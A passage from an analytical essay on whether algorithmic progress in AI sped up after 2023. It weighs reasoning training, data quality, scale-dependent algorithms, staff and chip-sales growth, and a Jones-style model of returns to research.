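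One bias probably makes these figures too low. The later GPT models on the fitted curve had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the whole improvement is attributed to compute. The curve is therefore too steep and underestimates the extra compute that would be needed to reach o1's score. The choice of benchmark biases the figures upwards, because reasoning helps most with questions whose answers a computer can check. About 10% of the benchmarks for which Ho and Berg could compare pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models barely stood out in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken.

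Extra computation accounts for part of the tenfold gain. The additional training used 20% more compute, which on a logarithmic scale is only about 8% of a tenfold increase. Longer answers explain much more. With extended thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens (word fragments). Ho and Berg compared the same model with thinking on and off, and attributed roughly half the logarithmic gain to reasoning training and half to the longer thinking.

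Half of a tenfold gain on this scale is about 3.2×. Even that half isn't purely a training effect, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking already wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If $A$ means efficiency at a fixed compute per answer, the first reasoning models count as a roughly threefold gain, perhaps less. But some of the other half is also algorithmic progress, because models had to learn to make use of long answers. Letting GPT-4o write twenty times as much would not have turned it into o1. No accounting rule cleanly separates this progress from the effect of the extra compute.

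### One jump or a faster path

If the whole tenfold gain occurred in the two years after April 2024, the steady efficiency growth needed to explain the faster rise in scores would drop from 34× a year to $34/\sqrt{10}$, or about 11× a year. The reported acceleration would then seem much less surprising.

But the scores of reasoning models have also kept rising faster than those of other models, which a one-off gain can't explain. Either developers kept finding better ways to do reinforcement learning, or they kept putting more compute into it. They certainly added compute. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more reinforcement-learning compute.

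Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to pre-train a base model and 5 on reinforcement learning. It keeps the same base model for the next two versions, but uses 50 units on reinforcement learning for the second and 500 for the third. Total training compute rises from 105 units to 150, then 600. An analyst who counts only pre-training compute would see no growth and attribute every improvement to algorithms.

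Reinforcement learning compute can grow this quickly only while it is a small share of the budget. In the example, the first tenfold increase raised the developer's total compute by 43%, the second quadrupled it, and a third would multiply it by more than eight. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget does. Uncounted compute could therefore produce several years of faster progress that would look like a lasting change of slope until it faded. If better methods are responsible for the steeper trend, this limit doesn't apply.

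Ho and Berg expected the returns to reasoning to stay high for at least another year, partly because the approach was new and researchers had probably not yet tried many of the easy improvements. If so, progress would be faster at first, but there is also reason to expect diminishing returns later. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, and Epoch AI links this to a test setting that reinforcement learning had not targeted. This suggests that progress is faster for some kinds of work than for others. Telling whether the gains came from better methods or more compute would require figures for reinforcement-learning compute at each major release, which companies don't publish.

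### Better data

$A$ includes data quality, so better training text raises it. It still matters whether a rise in $A$ came from better data or better algorithms, because developers improve the two in different ways, and those improvements may run out for different reasons.

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of the remainder. His main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. The two have practically identical architectures and training set-ups, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. No realistic amount of extra compute would have let a model trained on Llama 2's kind of data match Qwen3 on the abilities that people measure. Millidge suspects that Llama 2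 would do better on knowledge that nobody tests, such as the content of obscure forum posts from 2008.

Millidge's argument is partly about measurement, because data chosen to resemble the tests raises scores more than general ability, though he would also say that the tests cover much of what people want from a model. He offers no new measurements and describes the argument as "theoretically just vibes", drawn from his experience in the field.

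His other evidence is spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data and worked examples written by experts, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Developers also buy training environments for reinforcement learning, such as working copies of shopping sites where a model can practise placing orders. Ho puts the data-related costs of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. Millidge thinks it plausible that such spending has grown 3–4× a year, like compute, but says he lacks the data to claim it. If he is right, part of what looks like better training methods is the result of spending more on data each year, and efficiency would rise more slowly when measured in money than in FLOP.

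He proposed testing this directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute, to see which change helps more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports such an experiment, combining seven published model recipes, from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025), with seven public text collections from the same years. Training each model took between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because prediction error isn't comparable when the text differs.

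At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7-fold. The article states this as 3.24 times more gain from data. On the logarithmic scale that growth accounting uses, data contributed about two thirds and model recipes one third:

| Change, 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12× | 1.51× |
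| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both, measured together | 15× | 1.57× |

Multiplying the first two gains gives 44×, about three times what the researchers measured when they changed both. They report that data and recipe have mostly additive effects on the benchmark scores, but the gap in the table means one can't safely multiply separate gains to get a total.

Even the combined rate of 1.57× is well below the usual estimates of pre-training progress. The models were tiny by current standards, trained with at most a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, so they benefit most from careful filtering, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to model design are meant to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that experiments at 10^19 FLOP can't measure.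 The experiments also left out synthetic data and expert-written material, the parts of Millidge's argument most relevant to models since 2023. A large-scale comparison cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a smaller spread between existing datasets, with most common web datasets within 3× of one another in efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, though it reported a tenfold gain for its own new dataset.

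Distillation and synthetic data make efficiency gains harder to measure, because they usually rely on a larger model whose training compute isn't counted. Suppose a teacher model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a student that learns from its outputs reaches nearly the same ability with 10^24. Counting only the student's compute gives a tenfold efficiency gain. Adding the teacher's compute brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, and the gain disappears. If the teacher also serves customers or trains twenty other students, only part of its compute should be counted toward this student. Distillation can't explain all of the measured progress, however, since Ho notes that studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

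*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* deals with the problem by putting distillation and expert-written data in a separate category. It also separates out changes such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alter what a model can usefully do and are hard to express as a multiple of compute.

Better data would produce an acceleration only if its contribution had started growing faster. Millidge thinks that between 2022 and 2024 developers mostly increased model size, data volume and data quality while keeping the same core methods, and that true algorithmic changes had begun to matter more by 2025. The billions spent on experts and practice environments suggest that data also improved faster in the areas that benchmarks cover. No one has run the grid experiment separately for the years before and after 2023 with the kinds of data that frontier developers now use.

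### Algorithms whose advantage grows with scale

The accounting so far treats an innovation as a fixed multiple of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reasons to doubt this, the first being that most innovations seem to contribute little. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same prediction error. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and the largest change in normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, by 1.87. Different learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

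Four of these changes should together have given a 3.43× efficiency gain, but a Transformer with all four reversed was only 1.33× less efficient than the modern one. An old component probably works less well in a new design than in the one it was made for, so reversing one change at a time exaggerates its contribution. After adding results from other studies, the researchers could account for less than 100× of the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

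They then looked for gains that increase with compute, by training both LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. In each case the prediction error above an irreducible minimum $E$ followed a power law:

$$L - E = a F^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements had hardly changed the slope. Setting the errors of the two designs equal shows how much compute an LSTM needs, $F_L$, to match a Transformer trained with $F$:

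$$\frac{F_L}{F} \propto F^{\,s}, \qquad s = \frac{0.093}{0.067} - 1 \approx 0.39$$

Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.5.

The other scale-dependent change is a rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Researchers first followed a rule, named after Jared Kaplan, that put too much of any increase in compute into larger models. The later Chinchilla rule increases parameters and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from published formulas instead of training models, and found that it stays below 10× for most of the range from 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP.

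They extended these results to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for the frontier in 2025, and found a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 846× and the Chinchilla rule for nearly 10×, which together make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For 2012 to 2023 alone, the gain was 6,930×, or 2.23× a year.

### Faster compute growth without new ideas

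If part of the algorithmic advantage grows with compute, measured progress has two components:

$$g_A = g_{\text{new}} + s\,g_F$$

The first comes from new ideas. The second comes from using old ones at a larger scale, and it rises whenever compute growth does. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern Transformers gain about 63% a year on LSTMs if compute grows 4.2× a year, which implies an $s$ of 0.34, close to the 0.39 from the fitted exponents. With $s$ at 0.35 and no new ideas whatever, the measured rates would be:

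| Growth in training compute | Measured algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| 2× a year | 1.3× a year |
| 5× | 1.8× |
| 10× | 2.2× |
| 30× | 3.3× |

$g_A$ more than triples from the first row to the third, although only the budget has grown. An analyst would wrongly report a dramatic acceleration in algorithmic progress.

The result also depends on which older algorithm is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the method. Its efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2×, so it makes no progress by that measure. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of scale-dependent algorithms as weak evidence against inferring the future scale of algorithmic progress from the past.

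To explain the period since 2023, however, the mechanism requires an increase in compute growth that doesn't appear in the record. In the earlier example, compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3×. With $s$ at 0.35, scale accounts for 1.76× of the efficiency growth and new ideas for 1.71×. If new ideas kept coming at the same pace, a 90% faster rise in scores would require training compute to grow about 30× a year. Estimates for the leading models up to 2025 are far lower.

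Such an effect is more likely in reinforcement learning, because its compute has grown from a small base. Ho cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms made ability rise faster with compute. Better algorithms and fast-growing compute would then increase each other's benefits, though nobody has measured by how much in frontier models.

The extrapolation itself is highly uncertain. The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP and the others below about 10^18, so the headline figures extend the fitted lines by at least five orders of magnitude. Small errors in slope can therefore produce very large errors in the estimated gain. In a sensitivity check with a central gain of 3,360× for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The gain ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they held the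 measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they instead held the other coefficient of the power law fixed.

The fits are tight, with 95% intervals of at most ±0.001 on the exponents, but those intervals only cover scatter around a line within the tested range, not the possibility that the line bends. Ho remarks that the amount of scale-dependence may itself depend on scale. The LSTM's settings may also have been suboptimal, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a more thorough search for settings could narrow the gap or change its slope.

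No developer ever trained an LSTM with 10^23 FLOP, so the comparison at the frontier is with a hypothetical system. The study shows convincingly that the Transformer's advantage grew over the range tested, and makes it plausible that much of the measured progress before 2023 came from scaling up a few old ideas. It is weaker evidence about progress since then. Ho observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Algorithms whose gains depend on scale need that growth, and he thinks better data explains the improvement more easily.

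## Research labour and research compute since ChatGPT

Extra research effort is an obvious possible cause of any acceleration in algorithmic progress since 2023. People, money and chips flowed into AI soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. But it is harder to tell whether research itself started to grow faster, because companies rarely publish how many people work on their algorithms or how much computing power those people use.

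### What an ideal series would measure

An ideal labour series would add up the hours people spend on improving algorithms, training methods and data. It would give more weight to an hour from an outstanding researcher than to an hour from a beginner. Analysts usually have only a company's total staff, $H$, which is related to research labour, $L$, by

$$L = H \times s \times q$$

Here $s$ is the share of staff time spent on this research, and $q$ is the average quality of the researchers, measured against a fixed standard. Headcount grows at the same rate as research labour only if $s$ and $q$ stay constant.

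The ideal compute series would measure the FLOP used on experiments, such as small trials of a new design, tests of how a method scales, and failed runs. It would exclude the final training of released models and the computation that serves customers. The labour and compute series would both be monthly or quarterly and would start several years before ChatGPT.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures that AI companies could feasibly share, including staff numbers by seniority and role (researcher or engineer) and spending on experimental compute over time. Total research spending would also help if someone could adjust it for price changes. For example, if a laboratory's wage bill triples while the pay of an equally good researcher rises by 50%, its research labour has doubled. But the paper notes that no existing price index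 suits AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly but wages don't.

The top 1% of AI researchers in US industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, according to *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026). Earnings alone can't show how much of this rise reflects better researchers and how much reflects fiercer competition for the same ones.

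### Headcounts at the leading laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues, using Epoch AI's figures, report that total staff at the leading laboratories grew 2–3x a year over 2023–2025. They give the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic over 2022–2024, citing Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The two estimates cover some of the same companies and years, so their agreement adds little evidence.

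The sources agree less on individual companies. The forum post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives yearly growth of 2x for OpenAI, 2.4x for Anthropic and 1.4x for DeepMind. Using Epoch AI's data, it gives 1.7x for OpenAI and 3x for Anthropic. Market-research firms often give higher employee counts than the press reports that Epoch AI collects, and the post does not explain the gap.

Earlier staff growth can be measured only for OpenAI. The company had 52 staff in 2016, according to Epoch AI, and 375 in February 2023, according to The Information, so it grew about 1.35x a year. By late 2023 it had 770, more than double the number less than a year before. Its logarithmic growth rate rose from about 0.3 a year to at least 0.7.

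This is the sharpest sign of a break in any of the headcounts, but two counts more than six years apart give only an average growth rate, and hiring may have sped up well before ChatGPT. Anthropic's headcount can't confirm the pattern. It grew from 85 to 300 in 2023, but the company was founded only in 2021, so there is hardly any earlier trend to compare.

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Epoch AI counts the merged division's staff from then on, so Google's figures could jump a few months after ChatGPT's release even if Google hired nobody. Epoch AI also warns that the companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because many OpenAI employees do support work, while Google employees who do similar work may not be counted in its AI division.

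The research share of staff, $s$, probably fell after ChatGPT, because a company with a popular product needs salespeople, customer support and lawyers. Whitfill and Wu had to assume a constant ratio of research to other staff, because their data, from the company database PitchBook, do not separate the two. Job advertisements suggest that the ratio changes. Epoch AI found that, over about a year, the share of open positions in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Advertisements don't show how many people a company hires, and these are more recent than the 2023 hiring surge, but they suggest that headcount growth overstates the growth in research labour.

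Rapid hiring also lowers average experience. If nobody leaves, a company growing 1.35x a year has hired 26% of its staff in the past year, and one growing 2x a year has hired 50%. If newcomers do half as much useful research as established colleagues in their first year, average output per researcher would fall from 87% to 75% of an established colleague's when growth rises from 1.35x to 2x, and would stay there while growth remains at 2x.

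A hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 staff, 400 of them researchers, shows the combined effect. It doubles its staff in a year, but only 30% of the new hires are researchers, so it ends the year with 700 researchers, or 1.75 times as many. After adjusting for the fall in average quality, its research labour has grown about 1.5x. Before the hiring surge, research labour was growing 1.35x a year. In log rates, this acceleration is only about a quarter of what the doubling in staff suggests.

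The quality effect is temporary, and it may be small because laboratories hire experienced researchers from one another, which brings nobody new into the field. OpenAI and Anthropic together added about 610 people in 2023, according to figures in The Information. This is less than 2% of the roughly 34,000 AI researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues found working in the United States in 2020–2021. The two companies could therefore grow very quickly without visibly changing the total supply of researchers.

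### US researchers before ChatGPT

Akcigit and colleagues have the best long record of the people themselves. They matched the authors of published papers to US employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. A person counts as an AI researcher if AI or a neighbouring subject is the field in which they have published most. The 42,000 is the number who appear at any time in those two decades, and the number in each five-year period is smaller:

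| Period beginning | AI researchers | In industry | In universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6,800 | 3,500 | 3,800 |
| 2005 | 12,000 | 6,900 | 6,000 |
| 2010 | 19,000 | 12,000 | 8,200 |
| 2015 | 29,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 |
| 2020 | 34,000 | 22,500 | 12,000 |

People who moved between sectors appear in both of the last two columns. The number of researchers rose about 9–10% a year between the three full periods, and about 11% a year in industry. The slower growth after 2015 isn't reliable, because people had only two years to appear in the last period.

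The earlier growth rates may be too high. Anyone who has published a paper stays in the data as a researcher, so the total can grow even if the number of active researchers doesn't. The definition also covers mathematical optimisation and data science, so it includes many people who have never worked on training language models.

The records stop a year before ChatGPT, so they can't be used to test for a break in the trend. They do show that the wider supply of US researchers was growing far more slowly before 2021 than the 2–3x a year at a few companies. A laboratory can therefore sustain that rate only by hiring people from other employers or fields.

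The same data cast doubt on publications as a measure of labour. Researchers who moved permanently from a university to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year afterwards, compared with people who changed jobs within universities. If 100 academics each wrote two papers a year and 20 of them joined companies, annual output would fall from 200 papers to 174, although the same 100 people would still be doing research. Publication counts can therefore miss growth in research labour at the laboratories that matter most here.

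The median age of AI researchers in industry also fell over the two decades, from 39 to 37, while it stayed at 42 in universities. Average experience was therefore already falling slowly before ChatGPT. This slow decline slightly lowers the growth of quality-adjusted labour each year but doesn't create a break in the trend.

General programmer employment is a poor substitute for any of these series. AI researchers are such a small part of the software workforce that their number could double without affecting the total much. A Federal Reserve study found that growth in programmer employment slowed after ChatGPT's release, the opposite of what happened at the leading laboratories.

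### A worked test on paper counts

arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers before formal publication, has a category for artificial intelligence called cs.AI. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected its papers from 2021 to 2025 and describe an unprecedented surge after ChatGPT.

| Year | cs.AI papers | Growth on previous year | Log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | – | – |
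| 2022 | 14,805 | 18% | 0.168 |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 48% | 0.389 |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 51% | 0.414 |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 36% | 0.305 |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the table contains one growth rate from before its release and three from after. The later rates average 0.369, or 45% a year, an apparently large break from the earlier rate. Testing this break requires assuming that growth varied as much from year to year before ChatGPT as it did afterwards, because a single earlier rate can't show how much it varied.

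The three later rates have a standard deviation of about 0.057. Comparing their average with the one earlier rate gives

$$t = \frac{0.369 - 0.168}{0.057\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}}} \approx 3.0$$

With only two degrees of freedom, $t$ must exceed 4.3 to be significant at the 5% level. The actual result has a p-value of about 0.09. Growth in 2022 would have needed to be below about 9% for a break to be statistically significant. Even this test is lenient, because it assumes the borrowed variability is correct.

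Paper counts from before 2021 would help a lot. If the five growth rates before ChatGPT had all been around 18%, with the same scatter, $t$ would be about 4.8 and the threshold would fall to 2.4. But if papers had been growing by 40–45% a year before 2021, 2022 was a slow year and growth then returned to normal. The counts in Maganur and Kejriwal begin in 2021, so they can't distinguish these cases. An analyst could extend them by applying the same collection rules to arXiv's records, which go back much further.

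The closest long series here counts US researchers, not papers worldwide, and publications can grow faster than the number of authors for years. Its 9–10% growth makes an 18% baseline for papers look plausible but doesn't show how far growth in papers departs from that baseline in a typical year.

A confirmed break in papers still wouldn't establish one in labour. The number of papers rose 3.03-fold between 2022 and 2025. Had it kept growing by 18% a year, it would have risen 1.65-fold. The excess is a factor of about 1.8, and researchers could produce that without any additional growth in their numbers if two things happened over the three years:

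- each researcher wrote 35% more papers;
- the share of papers carrying the cs.AI label rose by 35%.

Language models make papers quicker to write, and Maganur and Kejriwal cite estimates that they were used in more than 10% of recent papers in some venues. The effect on the number of papers could be larger or smaller than that share. For example, it could be smaller because a model that polishes a paper's English may save its author only a few days.

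Authors can also give a paper several categories, so the collection includes papers whose main category isn't cs.AI, such as a survey of socially responsible algorithms filed mainly under computers and society. After ChatGPT, authors in education, law or medicine had more reason to add the cs.AI label to work on language models. Specialists in machine learning or language could also add it, even though those fields have their own categories.

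A sudden supply of new researchers also seems unlikely, because researchers take years to train and paper growth had already reached 48% in 2023. Most of the extra papers that year must have come from people who already knew how to do research. Some had probably moved into AI from other subjects, which increases AI research labour, but a computer scientist who switches to testing chatbots adds little to the work of making model training more efficient.

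### Chip sales and the size of the compute surge

The total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. That average doesn't show whether growth changed during the period, but quarterly sales do. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023 and now grows about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's H100 chip.

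Nvidia's sales show the timing. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for each of its AI chips, expressed as the equivalent number of H100s:

| Quarter | H100-equivalents sold |
|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71,000 |
| Q3 2022 | 74,000 |
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 |
| Q1 2023 | 92,000 |
| Q2 2023 | 212,000 |
| Q3 2023 | 343,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 |
| Q3 2024 | 832,000 |

Sales were nearly flat in the last three quarters of 2022 and began rising sharply in the second quarter of 2023. They grew 5.8-fold in the year to the end of 2023, then 2.4-fold between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024. This surge is much clearer than anything in the labour data, but the period before it is again very short, and three flat quarters at the end of one generation of chips are a poor guide to the usual rate of growth.

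Much of the surge came from a newer generation of chips. In the year to the end of 2023, the number of chips Nvidia sold rose about 2.7-fold, and computing power per chip rose about 2.2-fold as the H100 replaced the A100. On a logarithmic scale, the faster chips accounted for 44% of the growth in total computing power. Nvidia had started selling the H100 in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so some of the growth would have happened without ChatGPT. Demand after the release presumably determined how quickly customers bought the new chips.

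Adding up the whole database overstates sales growth in the first quarter of 2024, because the entries for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only then, although some of their AI chips were on sale earlier. Including them makes total sales rise by 73% in that quarter. Sales of Nvidia and Google chips, which the data cover in both that quarter and the previous one, rose by 30%.

A longer series suggests that growth in computing power has returned to its old rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months since 2019, or grown about 2.5x a year. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6x a year. The dataset covers the largest machines, not all chip sales, and contains only 10–20% of existing capacity. Still, its growth rate matches the 2.5x a year that Epoch AI finds for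 chip sales since 2024.

If sales also normally grew 2.5x a year before 2023, the year of 6x growth was a one-time jump that left sales about 2.4 times higher than they would otherwise have been. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Estimates of growth in computing capacity also depend on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world capacity grew 2.6x in a year when measured by arithmetic speed, but 4.6x when measured by ability to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Neither figure measures how much of the new capacity went to researchers.

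### Computing power for experiments

The only detailed breakdown of research compute at a leading laboratory covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development. About $500 million, or 10%, paid for the final training of released models. The other 90% went on experiments to see how methods scale, synthetic data generation, basic research and other development work.

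Epoch AI estimated this split by taking OpenAI's total computing costs from press reports and subtracting its own estimate of what the final training runs cost. It counted models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, to match the year's spending to the models that resulted. The remaining 90% is an upper limit on the share spent on experiments with algorithms, because it also includes preparatory runs for big models and any large models that OpenAI trained but never released.

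Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models, so the broad picture doesn't depend on one company. But these figures are all recent snapshots and don't give a rate of growth, either before or since ChatGPT.

Whitfill and Wu have a series for research compute at four laboratories between 2014 and 2024, but they had to construct it from training compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year, and they call the result the coarsest of their variables. Because the ratio is fixed, their research compute grows exactly as fast as training compute, and the two series have the same breaks in trend.

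The one-third ratio appears to conflict with Epoch AI's figures, which imply nine times as much spending outside final training runs as on them. The reported accounts probably count many runs besides the final ones as "training". Either way, final training compute is a bad guide to research compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI's spending on research and development computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

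OpenAI's spending on research compute rose 1.8x. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that performance grew about 2.5x a year while hardware cost grew 1.9x, so each year a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. These figures imply that OpenAI's research compute grew about 2.4x in 2025. This estimate is rough because it uses a projected budget, and hardware costs may not follow the prices OpenAI pays to rent chips.

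Epoch AI estimates from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company's total computing power grew around 4x a year in both 2024 and 2025. If this estimate and the one for research compute are about right, research's share of the total fell, probably because ChatGPT's users needed a growing share of the chips. Anthropic's compute spending is also rising 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, but its research compute may likewise be growing more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues assume that experimental compute grows about 3x a year, in line with the world's stock of chips. Judging by OpenAI's budget, that rate may have been somewhat too high for 2025.

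Since then, laboratories have started using part of their research compute to run AI systems that write code for their researchers. This use is closer to labour than to experiments, so the meaning of the research compute figure has started to change.

### Whether the two breaks coincide

| Series | Yearly growth before ChatGPT | Yearly growth after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all staff | about 1.35x (2016 to early 2023) | more than 2x in 2023 | Epoch AI, The Information |
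| US AI researchers | about 1.1x (2005–2015) | – | Akcigit and colleagues |
| cs.AI papers | 1.18x (2022) | 1.48x, 1.51x, 1.36x | Maganur and Kejriwal |
| Nvidia computing power sold per quarter | nearly flat (last three quarters of 2022) | 5.8x in 2023, then 2.4x | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI research compute | – | about 2.4x in 2025 | calculated from Epoch AI |

Staff, papers and chip sales all grew unusually fast in 2023, as one would expect if ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment, but the shared timing isn't strong evidence that it did. Yearly paper counts can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, which followed less than four months later, and the H100 arrived over the same period.

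Growth in chip sales had slowed again by 2024, while growth in papers peaked that year and staff numbers at the leading laboratories kept rising 2–3x a year into 2025. The growth rate of research labour could therefore have risen lastingly, while compute had a one-off jump. But the labour series with the most convincing growth before 2023 ends in 2021, and those that continue past 2023 count either all employees or all papers.

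The total resources going into AI probably started growing faster around 2023. A break from trend in research labour at the leading laboratories is plausible, but I am much less confident about its size, since changes in the mix and experience of staff could account for most of the rise in headcount growth. A break in experimental compute is only a guess based on chip sales, because the direct estimates begin in 2024.

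## What a break in research inputs implies for returns to research

If research effort began growing faster around 2023, algorithmic progress should have sped up too, but with a delay. The size of the speed-up depends on the returns to research, $r$, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forecasters also need $r$ to judge whether AI systems that do research could keep speeding up their own improvement.

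### The Jones model

The standard way to relate research to progress is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. In its simplest form, algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate

$$g_A = c\,R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where $R$ is research effort, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much progress speeds up when more people and chips work at the same time. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as efficiency rises. If $\beta$ is positive, a constant research effort produces slower and slower growth.

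Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that in many industries research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. The number of researchers needed to keep doubling computer chip density at the usual pace had risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s.

For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.43, doubling research effort raises $g_A$ by about 52%, while doubling efficiency lowers it by about 26%. To keep the pace of progress constant, a developer then has to increase its research effort by about 64% every time efficiency doubles.

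Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time shows how the pace changes:

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

Growth in research effort, $g_R$, pushes the pace up, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down. When the two effects cancel out, $g_A$ is constant, and

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = r$$

In the illustration, $r$ is 1.4. The ratio of the two growth rates equals $r$ only when growth is steady. The ratio is below $r$ while progress is speeding up and above $r$ while it is slowing down.

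The definition of $r$ in terms of cumulative effort needs a similar condition. If effort grows at a steady exponential rate, each doubling of cumulative effort eventually brings $\lambda/\beta$ doublings of efficiency. If effort were constant instead, each doubling would eventually bring $1/\beta$ doublings of efficiency, or 2.3 in the illustration, because the extra effort would come from more time rather than more researchers working in parallel.

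### Growth in total research effort

To estimate $r$, an analyst has to combine people, experimental compute and AI labour into a single growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

$$g_R = \sum_i S_i\, g_i$$

A company trying to minimise its costs will move money between inputs until an extra dollar brings the same benefit wherever it is spent. The percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of an input then equals that input's share of spending. If the company misjudges what its inputs contribute, the shares reflect its beliefs rather than the inputs' real effects.

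Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its research budget on people and two thirds on experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so the split is plausible. If research labour doubles in a year and experimental compute triples,

$$g_R = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.69) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1.10) \approx 0.96$$

which is growth of about 2.6× a year. With the two shares reversed, it would be 2.3×.

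AI labour is harder to include because its share of spending is unknown and can change quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this took AI labour from 0.05% to 5% of research spending, it would add about 0.1 to $g_R$, weighting each moment's growth by the share at that moment. Multiplying the yearly log growth rate by the final share would give 0.46, which is too high because the share was close to zero for most of the period. If AI labour kept growing quickly from 5%, its contribution would soon be much larger.

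### How progress adjusts after a break

Suppose $r$ is 1.4, $\lambda$ is 0.6 and research effort has long been growing at a log rate of 0.8, or 2.2× a year, so algorithmic progress has settled at 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, or 3.1× a year. Growth in research effort then rises to 1.2, or 3.3× a year, and stays there.

At first, progress continues at the same pace. It depends on how much research effort there is, and faster hiring doesn't change the number of researchers who already work there. But effort is now growing faster than it needs to in order to offset the growing difficulty of research, so the pace begins to rise:

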